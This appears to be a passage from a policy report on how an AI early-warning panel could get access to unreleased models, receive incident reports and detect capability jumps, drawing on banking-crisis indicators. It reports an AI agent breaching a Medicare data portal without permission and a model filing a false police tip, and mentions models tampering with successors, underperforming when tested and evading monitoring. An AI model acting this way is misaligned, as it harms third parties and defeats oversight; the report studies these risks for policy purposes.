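Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies also use new models internally, often long before selling them, and a misaligned model could tamper with its successor during that time. The danger also depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and outsiders cannot learn that by testing the finished product.

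A panel that issues warnings also needs to see models early. If it first sees a model on the day customers do, a bank or hospital that needs two months to prepare will get the warning two months late.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a company's public account can leave out. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. With access to private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, the company said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, but in the private one it said the overall figure plausibly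 exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions are defensible, but a panel that had read only the public one would have been less worried than the company was.

Such access can cover several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning text, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose private information only with the companies' approval. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when the companies release models. This suits a warning panel, because one that hears from companies only at releases will have the least information during long gaps between them.

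The EU scientific panel is poorly placed to get information about models that companies are still developing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how much information the Commission could demand at that stage.

### How long incident reports take

A panel also needs to hear when something has gone wrong, and a case from 2026 suggests that it might wait a long time. In June, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

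In July, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

Both delays look very long compared with the main reporting deadlines. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. SB 53 is a California law on the most advanced models.

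| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
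| SB 53 | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |

Neither company necessarily broke these rules. The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, and part of the Philadelphia delay came before Anthropic had noticed anything. The definitions are also narrow. SB 53 mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, as well as models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A false tip in a spam folder falls far short of that. The Medicare breach might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, but the company would report it to the AI Office in Brussels. Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Neither rule requires the company to tell the Australian government or the Philadelphia police.

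Minor incidents are valuable to a warning panel because they show what models do when safeguards fail, before anyone gets badly hurt. Companies could send the panel a short notice within five days of discovering that a model has acted on someone else's system without permission, whether or not it caused harm. The panel could then make sure that the affected authority knows. Staff would have to sort through many trivial notices, but that seems worth the effort. Short deadlines are workable in finance, where EU banks must report major computer incidents within 24 hours of becoming aware of them.

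Each notice should give the dates when the incident happened, when the company noticed it and when the company reported it to the relevant authority. A long delay in noticing suggests weak monitoring, while a long delay in reporting suggests reluctance or confusion about whom to tell. These problems have different remedies, so the panel needs to know where the delay occurred.

### Trade secrets and security

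Companies have serious reasons for limiting access. Anthropic argues that some relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It described its redactions to METR's October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy of this kind may also serve safety, because competitors that learned which methods speed up AI research might reach dangerous capabilities sooner. But a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same explanation, and the public could not tell the difference.

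Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Sixty part-time experts working from their own universities would probably be easier to attack than a specialist organisation.

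Some of the precautions are simple. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. OpenAI will provide Transluce's team with devices and workspace on its own premises. EU rules similarly let only a rapporteur and contributors read company documents, which makes sense for source code or training methods. But to vote on an alert, members mainly need to know how a model performed in tests and whether its safeguards held, and this information would be much less useful to a thief.

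Companies also want time to fix problems before the public hears about them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this as one of OpenAI's seven principles for assessors. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit. A panel could accept delayed publication as long as it received the findings immediately.

An independent body should judge disputes over redactions. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a disagreement to executives and then to the safety committee of the foundation's board, but that committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. A panel with secure facilities would be a better judge. If the law required companies to send it the complete version of every embedded assessor's report, the panel could check whether the redacted evidence supported the published conclusions, and report its finding without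 revealing the evidence. Companies might respond by inviting fewer assessors or showing them less, so lawmakers would have to make embedded assessment compulsory for the most capable models at the same time.

The panel would also have to decide how far to trust each assessor. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which the AI Office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Under such a system, Transluce would score higher for refusing payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Goodfire might score lower because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work, and Mowshowitz thinks that work looks much like contract work. Its findings could still be correct, but the panel would want a second source before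 basing a warning on them.

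## Telling a capability jump from ordinary progress

To recognise a capability jump, a panel needs a measurement that goes back far enough to show a trend. Several such measurements exist, but most work worst on the newest and strongest models, which a panel most needs to understand.

### METR's time horizon

METR, the nonprofit with embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and records their times. A model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

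OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the model usually works several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

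Time horizons have grown exponentially, so ordinary progress means a constant doubling time, which makes a jump fairly easy to define. But the doubling time can change. The research group Epoch AI found that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, roughly when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

METR has been running out of hard tasks. In February, METR (2026) described even its expanded set as "nearly saturated". The set had only 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% interval for that model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For the still stronger models of autumn 2026, the method can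 show little more than that their time horizons are too long for it to measure.

METR also needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and it doesn't test every model. Its tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, and models do worse on messier tasks. An eight-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a professional's full day of work.

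### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a model with a middling score on hard tests can rank above one with a high score on easy tests. Researchers can then compare models released years apart, even if the older tests are too easy for newer models.

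According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra's score is almost exactly on trend. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and at 14 points a year the best score would reach about 166 in early September 2026, when Astra was already in use.

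An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, did seem to break the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis based on the index, examined whether the model marked the start of faster progress. At 14 points a year, eight months of progress is about 9 points, while two months should bring only about 2. Yet by September the best public models were still close to the old trend, so the index would have offered little support for a panel that had announced a lasting acceleration in the spring.

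Index points are also not equal steps in ability. The essay *General capability* compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The statistical model determines the spacing of scores, so a rise of 14 points a year does not mean that models improve by the same amount every year.

An average can also hide a jump in a single ability. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index but only 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If a model made a sudden advance in biology and nothing else, its overall score might hardly move. Epoch AI also cautions that the acceleration since 2024 may be partly confined to areas like programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can train models more effectively.

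### Tests of specific dangerous abilities

A panel worried about biological weapons needs to test whether a model can help someone make or use them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

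Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model, and 20 of another 50 succeed with it. The model appears to raise the success rate from 20% to 40%, but with groups this small, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points. The result is consistent with a model that makes almost no difference and with one that nearly triples the number of successful attackers. Larger groups would narrow the range, at considerable cost.

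These tests come closer to measuring danger than any index does, but they reveal trends poorly. To show a trend, organisers would have to repeat the same exercise on each new model, with similar novices and the same time limit. Most results instead show whether one model has reached a level that its developer defined in advance as intolerable without strong safeguards. Such results are useful for warning about that model, but much less useful for warning about the pace of progress.

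### Training compute

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is valuable as an early-warning indicator because a developer has to plan it before the model exists. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A panel that watched only compute would miss a jump caused by a better algorithm, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take only about 7 × 10²⁴ and fall below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI uses its index to separate gains from more compute from gains due to better software.

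How a company uses its compute may be more informative than how much it uses in total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. A sudden shift of compute towards training a new model could give a panel some warning, if the company reports it promptly.

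### Why test scores can be too low

Benchmarks stop distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones once scores are near the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. A model far better than GPT-4.1 would gain three points at most, and progress would appear to slow when a panel plotted the scores.

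Weak elicitation has a similar effect. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, for example by giving it suitable tools, instructions and enough time. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, found in October that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. If the organisers had tested only the plain model, they would have underestimated what a well-funded user could do with it.

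Elicitation can also create false jumps. If a panel's testers had used plain Astra in one quarter and ProofCouncil in the next, they would have recorded a gain of two problems without any new model. A panel should therefore keep one set-up fixed to measure the trend, and use a second, given as much effort and money as possible, to estimate maximum capability.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model could perform below its real ability, or follow rules that it would break in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem, so a panel needs to compare the scores with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

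Tests can also overestimate a model, because it may have seen the answers in training or find a way to cheat. METR has people review suspicious runs for this reason. But an outside panel with limited time and access is probably more likely to underestimate a new model than overestimate it.

### The proposal to track perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and does not depend on test questions. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is four, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage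 in which a model learns to predict text. Most of the training that turns the model into a useful assistant comes later.

OpenAI published log-perplexities for 13 of its models, measured on material from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next piece of text rose from about 40% to 47%.

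Most of the change came in a few months. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but accepts it is possible, since OpenAI concedes that its test data is limited.

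Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed perplexity as a shared measure. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

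Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool". oaoage's Japanese summary of the reply, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists three drawbacks he saw in using loss as a limit. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Companies can shift a model's loss by changing how they train or evaluate it. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan supported the first point with a comparison of models on a capabilities index similar to Epoch's.

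| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A panel that tracked only perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, because GPT-4o and o3 look almost identical on that measure. It would have considered GPT-4.5 the most important of the four models.

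The other serious objection is that companies could game the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit on how low perplexity may fall. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might not catch subtler ones without studying the company's training methods and data. Larsen et al. still favour the proposal, ideally with added limits on developing new training methods. Without those added limits, companies could accumulate unused discoveries and advance very quickly once the perplexity limit was lifted or broken.

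Perplexity seems more promising as an indicator than as a limit. A company has less reason to distort a number that informs a panel than one that stops it from training its next model. The panel would have to follow each company separately, because each measures loss on its own code and only the slopes are comparable across companies.

### Are sudden jumps real?

Another limitation of perplexity is that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out in response to OpenAI's graph. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities really appear suddenly.

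*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's examples, performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Versions of GPT-3 could do almost no multi-digit arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, testing smaller models could give a panel no warning.

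Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often produced the jump. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model earns a point only if all five are right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises sharply, from 3% to 17% to 59%. In one large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how close they came, the sudden rises mostly disappeared.

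Later work gave each side some support. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on certain tasks stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below a particular level, even with smoother scoring. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. This sometimes let them predict when an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

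Scoring explains many of the jumps but probably not all. Both kinds of score are useful to a panel. Partial credit gives earlier notice that an ability is developing. All-or-nothing scores are often closer to what matters for harm, because a break-in fails if the program gets only four of five steps right. Smooth improvement in each step can still cause an abrupt change in how often attacks succeed.

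### Calculating the size of a surprise

Suppose time horizons have been doubling every six months, and past models have varied around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The last model was on the trend. Three months later a new model comes out, and testers measure its time horizon as four times the last model's, which is two doublings.

The trend implied half a doubling in three months, so the model landed 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 doublings above it, or 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3 standard deviations. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, a model would land this far above an unchanged trend about once in 740 times, so this result looks like a jump.

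The conclusion depends on knowing the scatter well. If the panel estimated the scatter from only ten earlier models, the chance rises to about 1 in 150. The conclusion would also be weaker if the last model had been half a doubling below the trend. Part of the gain would then be a return to the trend, and the new model would be only two standard deviations above it.

Measurement error is a bigger obstacle to detecting a jump. Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans about 3.6 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.93 doublings. Combining this with the ordinary scatter of 0.5 gives a total standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.93²) ≈ 1.06, so the same surprise of 1.5 doublings is only 1.4 standard deviations.

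| Extra measurement error (doublings) | Combined standard deviation | Size of the surprise | Chance if the trend is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 3.0 standard deviations | 1 in 740 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 2.1 standard deviations | 1 in 59 |
| 0.93, as for Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 1.4 standard deviations | 1 in 13 |

A panel that tested a dozen models a year with an error this wide would expect about one such surprise a year even if nothing had changed. The jump could still be real, so it makes sense to get a better measurement, using longer tasks or a different kind of test. How large a surprise should trigger a warning is a separate question, because it depends on how much harm false alarms and missed jumps would do.

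### A real surprise: the mathematics results of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of new mathematical results, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the release covered 372 open problems. The model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. At least three of the results were good enough to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A panel following the published indicators would have had some warning, but not from the general indicators.

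In September, GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level questions, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch declared the test saturated. At about the same time, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a harder test of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved. Astra solved two of them (3%), and four other models solved none.

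| Indicator | Latest reading before 6 October | Sign of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Unreliable above 16 hours | None; few tasks were hard enough, and they were mostly about software |
| Epoch's general index | 166 | None; about where the trend led |
| Epoch's mathematics index | 170 | A record, 4 points above Astra's general score |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Every problem solved at least once | Strong, but with no room left to measure more |
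| FrontierMath Erdős | 2 of 68 problems | Small, and with no earlier readings |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | Falling seven times faster since February | Very strong, but unpublished until 22 November |

The strongest signal was therefore private. Between February and October, log-perplexity would have fallen by about 0.015 on the old trend and by about 0.10 on the new one. A panel with access to OpenAI's figures could have seen by the summer that something unusual was happening, but it could not have told from them that mathematics would be affected first.

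The two Erdős problems were a better clue to the October results than they seemed. Leech and colleagues report that the model behind those results attempted about 4,000 problems and fully solved around 234, or 6%. Astra's success rate on the Erdős problems would have implied about 118 solutions from 4,000 attempts. This comparison is rough because the problems and models were different, but it suggests that much of the surprise came from the number of attempts. At $100 to $1,000 per result, a low success rate was enough to produce hundreds of discoveries.

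There had also been public announcements of an OpenAI disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with Claude Fable 5 in July, and OpenAI results on ten problems in August. Adamczewski and Bloom, who list these, treat such announcements as weak evidence of a trend because companies publicise successes and rarely report failures, costs or the amount of human help. This is fair, but a panel that ignored the announcements for that reason would have discarded one of the few public signs. It would have done better to ask the companies how many problems their models had attempted.

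First Proof's test came too late to help. It ran from 2 to 5 October, and the organisers published the results on 14 October. Astra and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than in the previous round, but each round had only ten problems, so a difference of two could easily be luck.

### A jump in capability is not always a jump in danger

The mathematics results were a major advance in capability with little immediate danger. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of any of them, though he expected some of the ideas to become useful eventually. A similar advance in finding software flaws would be more dangerous because attackers could use it the same day. When a panel hears of a jump, it should ask what harm the new ability makes possible, who can use it, and how soon defenders could respond.

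Danger can also grow without a jump in what the best models can do, for example when existing abilities become cheaper to use. Testing Astra on First Proof's ten problems cost $36, while the previous round with OpenAI's model cost $117. As prices fall, small criminal groups may be able to afford abilities that only governments could afford a year earlier.

Another is access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor or withdraw it. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks. First Proof found a much wider gap in mathematics. The open-weight Kimi K3 solved none of the ten problems, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. If an ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, this lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare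 after closed models acquire it. A panel should estimate the lag separately for each ability.

Kaplan wrote in his reply to OpenAI that Anthropic plans to combine a measure of overall capability with measures of how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. A model could become much better at evading monitoring, and so more dangerous than its predecessor, while its overall score stayed on trend. A panel that tracked only the overall score would have no reason to investigate.

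## Setting the threshold between false alarms and misses

A panel that has measured a surprise still has to decide whether it is large enough to justify a warning. If the threshold is low, the panel will raise many false alarms, and if it is high, the panel will miss real dangers. Economists have faced the same choice with banking crises and developed a method for setting the threshold.

### The signalling method

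Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, used what economists call the signalling method to test the credit-to-GDP gap, which became the best-known early-warning indicator in finance. The steps are as follows:

1. Choose an indicator. The credit-to-GDP gap is the amount by which a country's private debt, as a percentage of GDP, exceeds its long-term trend. If debt is 130% of GDP and the trend is 122%, the gap is 8 percentage points.
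2. Choose a threshold, such as 4 points. Every year with a larger gap counts as a signal.
3. Compare the signals with past crises. Borio and Lowe had 34 countries, with 38 crises between 1970 and 1999.
4. Calculate the hit rate, which is the share of crises that came with a signal, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of quiet periods with a signal.
5. Repeat with other thresholds and choose the best one.

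With a 4-point threshold and a one-year horizon, Borio and Lowe got a hit rate of 79% and a false alarm rate of about 18%.

Borio and Lowe adapted the method from Kaminsky and Reinhart, who had used monthly data and set each threshold at a percentile of the indicator's history over the whole sample, including years after the signal. An official in 1985 could not have known that threshold. Borio and Lowe therefore calculated each year's trend only from data up to that year, and set the threshold as a fixed number of points. They also measured booms that had built up over several years, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked at one year's growth.

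Economists often compare thresholds by their noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate. A lower ratio is better, and an indicator that signaled at random would have a ratio of 1.

| Threshold for the credit gap | Hit rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 79% | 0.29 |
| 4 points | 79% | 0.24 |
| 6 points | 55% | 0.25 |
| 8 points | 47% | 0.20 |
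| 10 points | 37% | 0.18 |

The ratio is best at 10 points, where officials would have missed almost two-thirds of the crises. Borio and Lowe preferred 4 points.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

A panel that simply minimised the noise-to-signal ratio could end up issuing almost no warnings. *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (Borio and Drehmann, 2009) demonstrated this problem with data from 18 industrial countries that had 13 crises between 1980 and 2003. One of its indicators gave a signal when credit was high and either property or share prices were too. The thresholds with the lowest ratio produced practically no false alarms but caught only one of the 13 crises.

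The alternative is a loss function, a formula that adds up the harm from both kinds of error. If θ is the weight on misses, between 0 and 1, then:

loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate

Borio and Drehmann tried several weights on misses relative to false alarms when setting thresholds for an indicator that combined credit with share prices. With a weight of 5% on misses, the best thresholds caught 46% of crises and gave false alarms 2% of the time. With a weight of 75% or more, they caught 92% and gave false alarms 11% of the time. Officials find it hard to state such weights, so as a compromise Borio and Drehmann chose the thresholds with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that caught at least two-thirds of crises.

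They also warned against taking any exact threshold seriously and recommended looking at ranges instead. With 13 crises, catching one more raises the hit rate by 7.7 percentage points, so the "optimal" threshold is always one that just catches another crisis.

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, made the test stricter by asking how much better off an official would be with the indicator than without it. Without it, an official can either never react, for a loss of θ, or always react, for a loss of 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if using it gives a loss below the smaller of these. They tested 89 indicators on 18 countries. Because banking crises are rare, they tried to predict asset price booms that led to weak growth. Their data included 24 such booms between 1979 and 2002.

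| Weight on misses (θ) | Best indicator | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Loss without it | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Global money supply above trend | 38% | 6% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | Global private credit above trend | 82% | 32% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | GDP above trend | 99% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

In the middle row, the loss is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.25. The indicator halves the loss for an official who cares equally about both error rates, but an official who cares mostly about one gains little. Alessi and Detken thought central bankers usually put less than half the weight on misses, because the public would be angry with an official who had "spoiled the party" over a false alarm.

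Their test still involved some hindsight, because they chose the best percentile for each threshold after seeing all the booms. The journal version is more modestly titled *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles* (Alessi and Detken, 2011). Some of the best indicator's success was probably also luck, because they picked it from 89 indicators using 24 events.

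### The area under the ROC curve

A panel may want to compare indicators before its members have agreed on how bad a miss is. Economists do this with the ROC curve, which plots an indicator's hit rate against its false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve summarises how good the indicator is. A perfect indicator has an area of 1, while tossing a coin gives 0.5.

The area is also the probability that the indicator was higher in a randomly chosen year before a crisis than in a randomly chosen quiet year. Suppose the readings before two crises were 9 and 5, and the readings in four quiet years were 6, 3, 2 and 1. The 9 is higher than all four quiet readings and the 5 is higher than three of them, so the reading before a crisis is higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, and the area is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875.

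Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, compared six indicators in 26 countries between 1980 and 2012. The credit gap had the largest area under the ROC curve from five to two years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing their debts was the best indicator. An AI panel might need one indicator for slow preparation and another for urgent action.

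The area under the curve averages over every weighting of false alarms and misses, including some that no sensible panel would choose. A panel that can tolerate only a few false alarms should compare hit rates at low false-alarm rates, where the indicator with the larger total area may have the lower hit rate.

### How the indicators performed in 2008

Good results on past crises are weak evidence, because economists choose the indicator and the threshold after seeing those crises. Borio and Drehmann therefore set their thresholds using data up to 2003 and tested them on the years 2004 to 2008.

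The combination of credit and share prices had been their best indicator, with a hit rate of 77% over three years, but it gave no warning of the 2008 crisis. In earlier booms, share prices had typically peaked about two years before property prices, but this time the interval was much longer.

The version that included property prices did better. With the most sensitive thresholds, it caught 57% of the crises under a narrow definition (seven countries) and 50% under a broad one (14 countries). But its false alarm rate was about a third, compared with 4–13% in the earlier period. Part of that increase comes from the short test period, since a signal in 2004 for a crisis in 2008 counted as false under the three-year rule. With the strictest thresholds, the indicator caught only the American crisis, and only if officials used a house price index covering ten cities. American property prices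 were more than 25% above trend as early as 2004 on that index, but never more than about 16% above trend on a national one.

The misses included Germany and the Netherlands, whose banks lost money abroad, while the indicator covered only domestic booms. An AI panel that monitored only companies in its own country would have the same weakness, because attackers can use a foreign model.

### The dispute over the credit-to-GDP gap

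The gap depends on a trend that is hard to estimate at the time. Suppose a country's debt has risen quickly to 150% of GDP, and an economist estimates the trend at 140%, which makes the gap 10 points. Debt then stays high for five years, so the economist revises the estimate of the earlier trend to 147%, which reduces the gap to 3 points. The debt figures were correct from the start, but a regulator who acted on the first estimate would seem to have overreacted.

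*The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) found that revisions to the US credit-to-GDP gap were about as large as the gap itself. Nearly all of them came from re-estimating the trend. With most ways of calculating the trend, the first and final estimates had opposite signs 25–40% of the time. When the first estimate was high enough to trigger extra capital requirements, the final one was also high in at most 40% of cases.

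Regulators following many of these methods would have made American banks hold more capital between 2001 and 2003, although the final gaps were not unusually large. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated that in mid-2003 the banks would have been up to $67.3 billion short of the required capital. They cite an estimate that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar of missing capital, which would mean up to about $125 billion less lending. Interest rates on loans would have risen only modestly.

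Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that officials should judge the gap only by how well it predicts crises. This is a strong answer to the point about revisions, because Borio and Lowe calculated their hit and false alarm rates from trends that used only earlier data, so those rates already include the harm from getting the trend wrong. The two sides also define false alarms differently. Edge and Meisenzahl count a signal as false if the final gap turned out to be small, while under the signalling method it is false if no crisis followed. The mid-2003 signal came about five years before the American crisis of 2008, at the very edge of the period that the ESRB's expert group would have accepted.

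Later research suggests that the credit-to-GDP gap is less sophisticated than it seemed, but has not found an obvious replacement. *Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) showed that the gap is nearly the same as the simple change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over 16 quarters. According to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*, Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman accept that the usual way of estimating the trend can create spurious movements, but they also found problems with the proposed fixes. Giese, Andersen and colleagues found in *The credit-to-GDP gap and complementary indicators for macroprudential policy* that the gap had given good advance notice of past banking trouble in Britain, but was not guaranteed to do so again.

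The gap therefore seems to be a poor measure of how much credit is too much, but a usable alarm. An AI panel will have the same difficulty when it estimates a trend in capability from the last few models, since a jump today may look like part of the trend in two years. The panel should keep a record of every estimate as first made, so that reviewers can later test what it could have known. It could also simply measure the change in capability over a fixed period, which doesn't require estimating a trend.

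### Why most justified warnings are false alarms

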